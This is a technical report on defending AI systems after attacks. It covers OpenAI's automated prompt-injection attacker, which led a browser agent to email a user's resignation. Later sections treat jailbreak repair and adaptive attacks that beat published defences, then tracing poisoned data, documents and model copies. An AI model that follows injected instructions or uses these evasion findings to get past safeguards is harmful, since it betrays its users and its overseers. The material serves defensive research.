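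OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can then revise the instruction several times before finalizing it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do. In one example, the attacker planted an email with a hidden instruction in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

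The company then trains the agent on the attacks that currently beat it. In December 2025 it reported that it had trained a new version of the agent this way and had already released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. When it sees criminals using a new technique, it can give that technique to the automated attacker and train the agent against the resulting variants.

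In the earlier formulas, a better attacker brings the search closer to the true maximum and raises the chance of discovery, *ε*. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and that the attacker can direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Google's tests involved single actions.

The account does not give attack success rates before or after retraining, the time from discovery to repair, or any effect on the agent's ordinary work. The release of a retrained agent shows that OpenAI can deliver such a repair to every user, but not how much safer it made them. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, another browser company, has similarly warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to it.

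### Replacing a model after a leak

Training a new model after the old one's weights are stolen may not stop attacks, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) measured this with image classifiers. Attacks built on leaked models succeeded 97.2% of the time on those models and 86.6% of the time on the replacement, even though the researchers had trained the replacement to be different.

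Their system, Neo, therefore pairs each replacement with a filter that recognises attacks built on the leaked version. It works in four steps:

1. The operator trains each version on the normal data plus some unrelated images, which differ from version to version. For example, one version might learn to label stop signs as cats, and another might learn to label a different road sign that way. An image generator supplies these extra images, and the operator keeps them secret.
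2. The versions give nearly the same answers on normal images, but their losses differ elsewhere in ways that an attacker can't easily predict.
3. After a leak, the operator retires the stolen version and deploys a new one. It keeps the stolen version to check incoming images.
4. For each image, the filter takes the label that the new version chose and computes the loss for that label on both versions.

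An attacker adjusts an image until its loss for the false label is extremely low on the stolen version. The same image usually has a higher loss on the new version, even if it still fools it. The filter measures this gap:

gap = loss on the new version − loss on the stolen version

For a normal image, the gap is close to zero. The filter flags an image if the gap is above a threshold, which the operator sets using harmless images. After several leaks, the filter compares the new version with every stolen one and uses the largest gap.

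Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four tasks, including face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 98.9% at a rate of 1%. The extra training images reduced accuracy on normal images by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

The protection weakens as more versions leak. An attacker with several versions can look for an image that fools them all, but that image fits each one less closely. On a standard set of small images, the average gap fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the share of attacks the filter caught fell to 81%. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20% of attacks worked against the new version. By this standard, Neo survived an average of 7 to 11 leaks, depending on the task and the attack. Methods they adapted from earlier research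 survived fewer than two.

Adaptive attacks reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by up to 1.7. The most effective ones altered the stolen models to imitate a new version. Attackers could also make their images fit the stolen models less closely, but those images were less likely to fool the replacement.

Some of these standards are lenient toward the defender. If 20% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs five attempts on average, which may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for controlling entry to a building. With a 5% false positive rate, the defender would reject 50,000 of every million harmless images. When the researchers allowed no false positives, Neo could withstand only about four leaks against the attack it handled worst.

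The filter also gets slower with each leak because it has to run every stolen version. After seven leaks, the time to classify one image rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds on the largest task. Keeping the old versions on the server is also risky, since a new attacker who breaks in can steal them all at once.

Neo depends on the operator noticing each theft. The training data and the secret images must also stay offline, and the tests assume that the attacker has only 10% of the original training data and can't get a similar model elsewhere. All the tests used image classifiers. With a language model, a thief may not need to attack the replacement, because the stolen copy can answer harmful questions itself. A new version would protect the operator's service but wouldn't stop the thief from using the stolen copy.

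### Choosing a repair

| | Filtering | Retraining | Replacement after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to build and test, sometimes days to deploy | Months for KataGo; OpenAI gives no figure | A full training run, unless the operator has spare versions ready |
| Main cost | Checking every request | Finding new attacks to train on | Training new versions and running the stolen ones on every input |
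| Reach | Known attacks and close variants, on traffic that passes through the filter | Every updated copy of the model, with partial protection against new attacks | Attacks built on stolen versions, for a limited number of leaks |
| Side effects | Blocks some harmless requests | May weaken ordinary performance | Slightly lower accuracy, more rejected inputs and slower answers |

For most attacks on a hosted model, the operator should filter first and retrain later. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day and retraining takes 60 days. Without a filter, the attack succeeds 1,200 times before retraining finishes. If the operator installs a filter after two days that stops 95% of attempts, it succeeds 98 times (2 × 20 + 58 × 1). Retraining is then worth the expense only if it stops variants that the filter misses, or lets the operator loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests.

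A filter is also easier to undo than retraining. If it blocks legitimate users, the operator can switch it off and lose only the protection it gave. Reversing a bad retraining run means going back to the vulnerable weights and losing any unrelated improvements the developer made in the same update.

The order changes if attackers have broken into the server, because they may have stolen the filter as well as the model. If so, they can test attacks against both in private, and a small update to the filter may not stop them for long. The operator first has to close the route they used to get in, because the number of replacements is limited and each further theft would use one up.

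## Checking whether the fix holds

When a new filter or retrained model is ready, the operator has to find out whether it stops the attack in general or only the copy that somebody reported. A thorough check has four steps:

1. Replay the original attack against the repaired system.
2. Try variants that nobody used in building the repair.
3. Tell skilled testers how the new defence works and let them redesign the attack around it.
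4. Measure how much the repair harms legitimate use.

### Replays and variants

A few blocked replays of an attack are weak evidence that the fix works. If the fix lets through one attempt in 100, there is a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance that it will block 50 replays in a row. It takes about 300 blocked replays in a row to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the operator notices and closes the account first.

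What gets through also matters. Anthropic says that in the few cases its new Fable 5 classifier doesn't block, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Developers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can distort the result. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind FAR.AI's leaderboard and compares its automated grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

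Suppose a repair reduces an attack's true success rate from 50% to 1%. With this grader, the measured rate would fall from about 39% to 3%, so a 50-fold improvement would look like a 13-fold one. Three-quarters of the apparent successes after the repair would be grading errors. Staff can correct these errors by reading the apparent successes themselves, since a good repair leaves few of them.

Variants are a harder test than replays, as the Rapid Response experiments showed. Timm and colleagues produced variants by combining 67 mostly public techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

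On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) met this standard, compared with 385 of the tester's (77%). But the tester did better mostly in fields where random search had already succeeded. A developer can therefore use a low-effort random search to find where a repaired model is weak, though the search will understate how weak it is.

### Testers who know the defence

Researchers working on image classifiers learned to distrust tests that use a fixed set of attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no developers of new defences tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 recent defences they examined, most of which gave no extra protection.

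The original tests failed partly because developers had reused attacks designed for other defences. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, but Tramèr and colleagues had to tailor each one to its target. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, so they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the 13th did not reply.

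The same thing happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of them show how a defence can pass a replay and then fail an adaptive test. The figures are for prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents:

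| Defence | How it works | Success rate of known attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

A developer who tested only known attacks would have had good reason to release all three.

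Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. One defence, MELON, relies on a hidden check. Adaptive attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details. Hiding the check therefore gave a little protection, but an operator can't count on it staying secret.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On selected tests, the contestants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a single tester would outperform the program.

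These tests were severe because the researchers put no tight limit on computing power and, when attacking filters, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which an operator could hide. They wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how difficult that would be. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Commercial models with several layers of defence do much better, but adaptive attacks remain their main weakness. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed methods of disguising a request produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5, a success rate of 0.04% for Fable 5. Attacks that used feedback or persuasion accounted for 94% of all confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5, so a test limited to fixed disguises would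 have missed nearly all of them.

Failed attacks can't prove that a defence is safe, so reporting how much effort a successful attack takes is more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. A serious attacker could still put in seven hours of expert work.

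A developer can check a repair by comparing how long testers take to find a jailbreak before and after it. If they needed seven hours before the repair and still need seven hours afterwards, it has blocked one attack without making the system much harder to break.

The operator should usually release a filter after the quicker checks and let adaptive testing continue while it is in service. If a jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day, waiting two weeks for the testing to finish would allow another 280 successes. Retraining is harder to reverse, so there is more reason to finish the adaptive test first.

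### The cost to legitimate users

To measure the harm to legitimate use, the operator runs the same harmless requests through the old and new systems. The sample has to be large. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain only one extra false alarm on average, which could easily be chance. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 200 false alarms instead of 100.

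The operator also has to decide which blocks are errors. Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that forces a jailbreak to go further before it reaches anything dangerous. Scanning publicly accessible systems is in a category where Anthropic allows many requests but deliberately blocks a large share. The classifiers are not meant to block debugging or installing security patches at all. If a repair causes more blocks on debugging or patching, the classifier has become less accurate, whereas more blocks on scanning may only mean that Anthropic has widened the margin.

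Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocked additional requests, including some in the second category. Users had complained about excessive restrictions even before the repair, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 inconveniences users less than refusing the requests outright, but users still lose the better model they were paying to use for that work.

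### Testing again after an update

A repair can pass every test and then weaken when the developer changes the model. In the red-team study, a single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The study doesn't establish the cause. Developers can detect such changes by rerunning every past attack on each new version, but they still need new adaptive tests.

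Progress can also be uneven across fields. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5 when an expert chose the combinations. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

The result for biology is also less reassuring than it looks, because the automated grader missed about a third of real jailbreaks in that field. A technique that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% the researchers required, so they could have rejected it.

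### How often a strong jailbreak is available

Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks after developers fix old ones, so one useful measure is how much of the time an attacker has a working jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 forecast for its weapons safeguards was that attackers would have one on no more than one day in every 5 to 10. The forecast covered only universal jailbreaks that preserve most of the model's ability and that anyone could find with an ordinary internet search.

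Let *D* be the average number of days from a jailbreak's publication to its repair, and *T* the average number of days between new jailbreaks. If they don't overlap, then:

share of days with a working jailbreak = *D* ÷ *T*

For a share between one in five and one in ten, *T* has to be between 5 and 10 times *D*. For repair times in the range Anthropic expects, from days to months, the gaps are:

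| Time from publication to repair | Gap between new jailbreaks for 1 day in 5 | Gap for 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 10 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 60 days | 300 days | 600 days |

If jailbreaks appeared at random and sometimes overlapped, the gaps in the top row would be about 9 and 19 days, so overlap makes little difference.

A few slow repairs can greatly raise the average repair time. Suppose the developer repairs nine in ten jailbreaks within two days and the tenth takes 60 days. The average is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 days, and a new jailbreak can appear only once every 39 to 78 days. The one slow repair accounts for more than three-quarters of the total time. *D* also includes the time it takes Anthropic to hear about a jailbreak.

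Anthropic gave several reasons for its forecast. Strong jailbreaks are hard to find, and fixing one kind can protect against others. The classifiers also block only a few subjects, and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, so few users have a reason to look for a jailbreak. The last reason is weaker for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which interrupts ordinary programmers. The forecast covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it may not apply to that filter.

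To check the forecast, outsiders would need a list of public jailbreaks with the dates when each one appeared and stopped working. The available evidence is much thinner. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had used the model for only three days by then. Any count also depends on who decides what qualifies as a jailbreak. Someone claimed one soon after the model's launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was real.

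The forecast is plausible but untested. AISI's results show that experts can find universal jailbreaks, but experts may report them privately, in which case they don't add to the number of days on which the public can use one.

Even if it is right, its importance depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. In a 60-day project, a jailbreak would be available on only 6 to 12 days. Using one can also take time. In Anthropic's public challenge, people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one, and they had feedback on their answers, which a criminal would lack.

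An attacker who could get all the help they need in one session would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. If each jailbreak takes two days to fix, that wait might be a week or two. Anthropic acknowledges that it is less sure of its safeguards against attackers who need help only briefly.

### Where known attacks still work

Anthropic's forecast covers one company, but an attacker can try several. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and each has a working jailbreak on one day in ten, independently of the others. At least one model is then open to attack on 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of days. If each has a working jailbreak on one day in five, this rises to 59%. If one company never repairs a jailbreak, an attacker has a model to attack every day.

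FAR.AI's tests suggest that this last case is realistic. Using combinations of known techniques, Timm and colleagues found these numbers of universal jailbreaks in July 2026:

| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The researchers mostly rewrote published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The underlying techniques still worked on two of the four models, so a developer that blocks only the published wording has fixed very little of the problem.

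The zeros do not show that the other two models are secure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which made up most of the successes in the red-team study. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the counts for Grok and Gemini don't directly measure how much an attacker would gain.

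Attacks on downloaded models can keep working indefinitely, because a developer cannot recall the weights or force anyone to install a safer version. Models with downloadable weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, to draft harmful requests and write the sample answers on which they based their grading criteria.

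Old copies of software can also remain vulnerable after a fix is released. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded payment, used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks multiply after a flaw is disclosed, so the flaw can cause more harm than before, even once most people have patched it. If 95% of computers have the patch but attacks rise 100-fold, about 100 × 0.05 = 5 times as many attacks will succeed as before, assuming attackers choose targets at random. The increase varied enormously between flaws, so this will not always happen.

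The comparison with software is too optimistic about whether users will install a fix. WannaCry's victims stood to benefit from the patch, and many would have installed it if they had understood the danger. But someone who downloads a model to get help with a crime wants the safeguards to fail and will keep the vulnerable version. Updates do help honest owners, such as a company whose downloaded model reads email and could be compromised by a prompt injection.

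### Sharing attacks between developers

Developers can close some of these gaps by warning one another. Suppose one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, and the competitor would have taken another 30 days to discover it. If the company reports the jailbreak immediately and the competitor needs 2 days to build a filter, the competitor's customers are exposed for 2 days instead of 32.

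The industry has begun to organise information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a sharing agreement announced in March 2025, a February 2026 progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities, and a May 2026 brief that also covers incident reporting and response.

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It agreed to share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. Other developers would benefit only if someone passed the information on to them.

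Researchers can also warn several companies at once. Before publishing its results, FAR.AI gave the leading developers an unredacted report. Governments, other developers and established security researchers can request a copy. The public version omits the details an attacker would need.

A useful warning has to describe the technique as well as the prompt, because attackers can easily change the wording. Recipients can then generate variants and train a filter on them, as in Rapid Response. They should check shared examples as carefully as those from their own users, since an attacker could try to poison several companies' filters through the same channel. Each additional recipient also makes the warning more likely to leak while the attack still works.

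A warning is of limited use to a company that lacks the defences to act on it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. A company that receives a list of jailbreaks can block those techniques within days, but it can't build those layers as quickly. The developer of a downloadable model can use the warning to improve its next release, but the copies people already have stay vulnerable.

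## Tracing an attack to data, documents or model copies

A filter or a retrained model can stop an attack while leaving its source in place. If a supplier sold the operator poisoned images, the next delivery may contain more of them. Traceback means working back from a failure to the data, document, participant or model copy that caused it. It often starts with one misclassified input found after deployment.

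### From a wrong answer to the training records

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, describe how to find the poisoned training records behind such a failure. Removing one record at a time rarely changes anything, because most poisoning attacks need a group of records to work. Testing every possible group would take far too long. Their software therefore narrows the search by discarding innocent groups:

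1. For each training record, it estimates how the model's weights would change if the model forgot that record. A model that has forgotten a record gives every possible label the same probability.
2. It divides the records into two clusters, so that records with similar effects on the weights are together.
3. For each cluster, it briefly trains a copy of the model to forget that cluster while still answering correctly on all the other records.
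4. It gives this copy the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the cluster is innocent and the software discards it.
5. It splits the remaining records and repeats the test until it can discard nothing more. The records left over are the suspected poison.

Making the model forget clean records doesn't weaken the wrong answer, because the poisoned records then make up a larger share of what the model has learned. The software measures the model's confidence in the wrong label by the loss for that label, and a lower loss means higher confidence.

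Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of road signs in four groups: 400 stop signs, 250 yield signs, 300 speed limits and 50 poisoned images. The poisoned images show stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits. The deployed model reads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit with a loss of 0.10, or about 90% confidence. The search might go like this:

| Round | Cluster that the model forgets | Loss for the wrong label | Decision |
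|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop signs and yield signs (650) | 0.06 | Discard |
| 1 | Speed limits and poison (350) | 4.8 | Keep |
| 2 | Speed limits (300) | 0.08 | Discard |
| 2 | Poison (50) | 5.0 | Keep |

A loss of 5.0 corresponds to less than 1% confidence. Forgetting either half of the last 50 images would also weaken the wrong answer, so the search stops there.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. In one test on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. With a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 98.9%, the method would find 4,945 of them, miss 55 and flag about 25 clean images.

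The poisoned records that tracing misses may contribute little to the attack. In a test where the trigger was an ordinary pair of glasses, leaving out the missed records reduced the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned records were left out at random.

The method can also show that poison didn't cause a failure. If forgetting either cluster in the first round weakens the wrong answer, the software can't discard either one, so it treats the failure as an evasion attack or an ordinary mistake. It classified all of about 2,500 such failures correctly.

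All these tests used classifiers, and the largest training set had 2.6 million images. Tracing a failure through that set took 209 minutes on one graphics processor. Since the time grows in proportion to the number of records, a billion records would take about 55 days at the same speed. An operator could split the work across many machines, but each record would take more computation with a large language model.

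### Scoring one record at a time

Influence estimation scores each training record by how much it contributed to the failure. The best-known version approximates the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. When Shan and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, its precision and recall were both below 69%. They attribute the poor accuracy to each poisoned record having little effect by itself. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

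Later methods are simpler to compute. During training, each record pushes the weights in a particular direction. If the same push makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, the record gets a positive score. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe a method that adds up these scores over the course of training:

score of record *z* = sum over stages *t* of *η*ₜ × [ *g*ₜ(*z*) · *g*ₜ(*a*) ]

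Here *g*ₜ(*z*) is the gradient for the record, which gives the direction and size of its push at stage *t*, *g*ₜ(*a*) is the gradient for the failing input with its wrong label, and *η*ₜ is the weight for that stage. The GAS method, from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), compares only the directions of the two gradients, so a few records with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

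GAS ranks records without a cutoff, so it needs a separate rule for deciding which ones to flag as poisoned, whereas Poison Forensics returns a definite set. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that both methods perform worse when the training data is unbalanced.

### Poison that looks clean

Some attackers leave the labels correct and alter the images too slightly for a person to notice. These poisoned images are harder to separate from unpoisoned data. On CIFAR-10, Poison Forensics took an average of 10.7 rounds to trace one such attack, compared with 3.2 for an attack that used false labels. The lowest recall in the nine tests, 96.8%, also came from attacks of this kind.

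Attackers who know about the tracing can try to make the poison affect the model's weights in the same way as innocent data. Shan and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model. As the poison became better disguised, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tracing still had 95.9% precision and 96.7% recall. Disguising the poison further stopped the attack from working. Poison has to change the model to cause a failure, and the tracing software measures that change, so an attacker can't easily hide the change without also preventing the failure.

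Shan and colleagues designed these attacks against their own system, which makes the results less reassuring. Rose and colleagues later built attacks that evade tracing methods based on forgetting. These attacks exploit the fact that the quick training in step 3 differs considerably from removing the records.

### Documents that a language model retrieves

A company that rents a language model can't inspect its weights, so it can't use the methods above. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that traces a wrong answer to poisoned documents without access to the weights. It needs the user's question, the wrong answer and the document collection. The company can collect the question and answer through a feedback button. The company also has to preserve the collection as it was when the failure occurred,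 because the system can't find documents deleted since then.

1. The software retrieves the five documents that best match the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each document encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the documents that do and retrieves others to replace them.
4. It stops when the language model has judged five documents innocent.

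This avoids searching through millions of documents. A poisoned document has to match the question closely, or the chatbot would not have retrieved it.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three document collections. It missed between 0% and 3.2% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of clean ones. When they redesigned the attacks to mislead the judging model, RAGForensics missed up to 4.7% of poisoned documents.

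Even a low miss rate can leave an attack working, because one planted document may be enough. Suppose an attacker plants five documents and the software has a 3.2% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.968⁵ ≈ 15%.

The operator can check by removing the flagged documents and asking the question again. Zhang and colleagues treat a repeated wrong answer as evidence that the model is at fault. But a poisoned document that the software missed could also cause the wrong answer, so the operator should read the remaining documents before blaming the model.

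RAGForensics can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because it looks for documents that support one particular answer. It also depends on honest reports, because the judging model doesn't check whether the answer is true. If a user reports a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics will flag the documents that support it, so an attacker could use false reports to get accurate documents deleted.

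### Instructions hidden in a long context

One of the three attacks planted instructions in the documents instead of false information. RAGForensics missed at most 1.2% of these documents, and a much simpler method, asking the chatbot which documents it had used, missed at most 1.6%. But the simpler method missed between 17% and 33% of the documents poisoned with false information. Planted instructions therefore seem easier to trace than false claims, at least when each is in a short, separate document.

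An instruction may be harder to find in a long report or a chain of emails. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer and looks for the passages in the model's context that led to it. The researchers planted the malicious passages themselves, so they could check whether the tracing found the right ones.

The most obvious way to find the passage that caused a failure is to delete each passage in turn, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. With 1,000 passages, this takes 1,000 runs. If a single passage is responsible, repeatedly testing half of the remaining passages reduces this to about 10 runs. But deleting one passage won't change the answer if another passage causes the same failure, so an attacker can defeat the one-at-a-time search by planting the same instruction in two passages.

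Any such search needs a log of the full text that the model received. It finds the passages that influenced the output, whether or not they are malicious. TracLLM, for example, can also find the passages that support a correct answer, so someone still has to read the passages and decide whether they are part of an attack.

A system called CodeTracer does similar work for programming assistants, but traces insecure code suggestions to poisoned samples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports tests in which attackers knew exactly how CodeTracer worked and tried to disguise the samples or mislead the language model that judges them. CodeTracer still performed well, while the methods it was compared with failed completely. When the researchers planted four kinds of attack together, CodeTracer found most of the samples responsible for the one under investigation.

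### Participants in shared training

In federated learning, several participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends them the current model. They train it on their own data and send back the changes to its weights, which the server combines. The server never sees any poisoned records, so an investigator has to trace the failure to a participant.

Jia and colleagues built FLForensics for this purpose. During training, the server saves the model and every participant's update at selected rounds. With 100 participants, a 100-megabyte model and 20 saved rounds, this takes about 200 gigabytes. When someone later finds a misclassified input, the software gives each participant a score:

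*s* = − sum over saved rounds *t* of *α*ₜ × [ *G*ₜ · *u*ₜ ]

Here *u*ₜ is the participant's update, *G*ₜ is the gradient of the loss for the wrong label, and *α*ₜ is the size of the server's adjustment in that round. The score is positive if the participant's updates made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

An honest participant can also have a high score. If the wrong label is "speed limit", a participant with thousands of genuine speed-limit photographs pushes the model towards that label for many inputs. FLForensics therefore calculates another score, *s*′, for a different input with the same label. The attacker's updates should have little effect on that input, while the honest participant's should have a large one. For example:

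| Participant | *s* | *s*′ | *s*′ ÷ *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Honest, with many speed limits | 7 | 9 | 1.29 |
| Honest, with few speed limits | −1 | −1 | Not needed |

The software groups participants with similar scores and keeps only the groups with a positive average *s*. It then sets a threshold by dividing the total *s*′ of those groups by their total *s*, here (1 + 9) ÷ (8 + 7) = 0.67. The attacker's ratio is below the threshold, so the software flags the attacker and clears the honest participant.

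Jia and colleagues tested this on five datasets, usually with 20 attackers among 100 participants. They report that it traced the attackers accurately, even when the attacks were designed to evade it. They also prove that the scores separate attackers from honest participants under certain assumptions, but acknowledge that those assumptions may not hold in practice.

Because the threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, at least one group is always at or below it. The software will therefore flag someone whenever any group has a positive average *s*, even if every participant is honest and the failure was an ordinary mistake. The operator has to establish that poisoning occurred before using the result, and Jia and colleagues describe a way to adapt FLForensics for that check. FLForensics also doesn't cover attacks that make the model worse at everything.

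### Shared training under encryption

Hospitals or banks that want stronger privacy than federated learning provides can use secure multi-party computation. They split their data into encrypted shares and send these to several servers, which jointly train a model without seeing the data. The servers therefore can't inspect the data for poison.

An earlier system, Camel, makes the model forget one data owner's contribution at a time and checks whether the failure disappears. Rose and colleagues point out that this works well for a single attacker but not when the poison is spread among several owners. Suppose two owners each contribute the same 50 poisoned images. Forgetting either set leaves the other in place, so the failure continues and both owners appear innocent.

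UTrace avoids this by scoring records instead of testing what happens without them. It scores each record by comparing its gradient with that of the failing input, then combines the scores of only each owner's most relevant records, because an average over all of them would hide a small amount of poison. If an owner has 10,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.0045 over all the records but 0.9 over the top 50.

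Data owners may have deleted their data by the time somebody notices the failure, sometimes because the law required it, so UTrace saves a compressed record of the gradients during training. UTrace reveals only a score for each owner, since scores for individual records could expose private information.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on four datasets and ten attacks, and report that it works with small amounts of poison and with several cooperating attackers. They designed it to make few false accusations, because a wrongly accused hospital or bank could face legal consequences. It covers attacks that cause a particular wrong answer, not those that reduce overall accuracy. They also assume that people who report failures are honest, though a malicious user could submit a report to incriminate a data owner.

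### Tracing an evasion attack to a buyer's copy

An evasion attack, which leaves no poison in the training data, may still contain traces of the model the attacker used to prepare it. For example, someone might use their own self-driving car to work out how to deface a road sign so that other cars misread it. *Sitatapatra* (2019) reports that a simple classifier could often tell which version of a model an attacker had used. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes that a seller give each buyer a slightly different copy of a model, so that an attack built on one copy is less likely to work on the others.

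Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies that make the source easier to identify. Each copy combines the same main classifier with a small network called a tracer:

output of copy *i* = *C*(*x*) + *α* × *T*ᵢ(*x*)

*C* is the main classifier, *T*ᵢ is the tracer in that buyer's copy, and *α* is a small weight such as 0.15. The tracer is deliberately easy to fool, so an attacker who probes the copy mostly exploits its tracer. Each tracer arranges its outputs in a different order, so an image made to fool one affects the others differently.

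The investigator runs the attack image through every tracer and subtracts each tracer's score for the likely true label from its score for the false label. If the differences for three copies are 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3, the second copy is the likely source. The seller has to keep all the tracers and a list of which buyer received each copy.

With five copies and *α* at 0.15, the method identified the right copy in 90% to 98% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The tracers reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. The tests used digital images, so they don't show whether an investigator could trace an attack from a photograph of a defaced sign.

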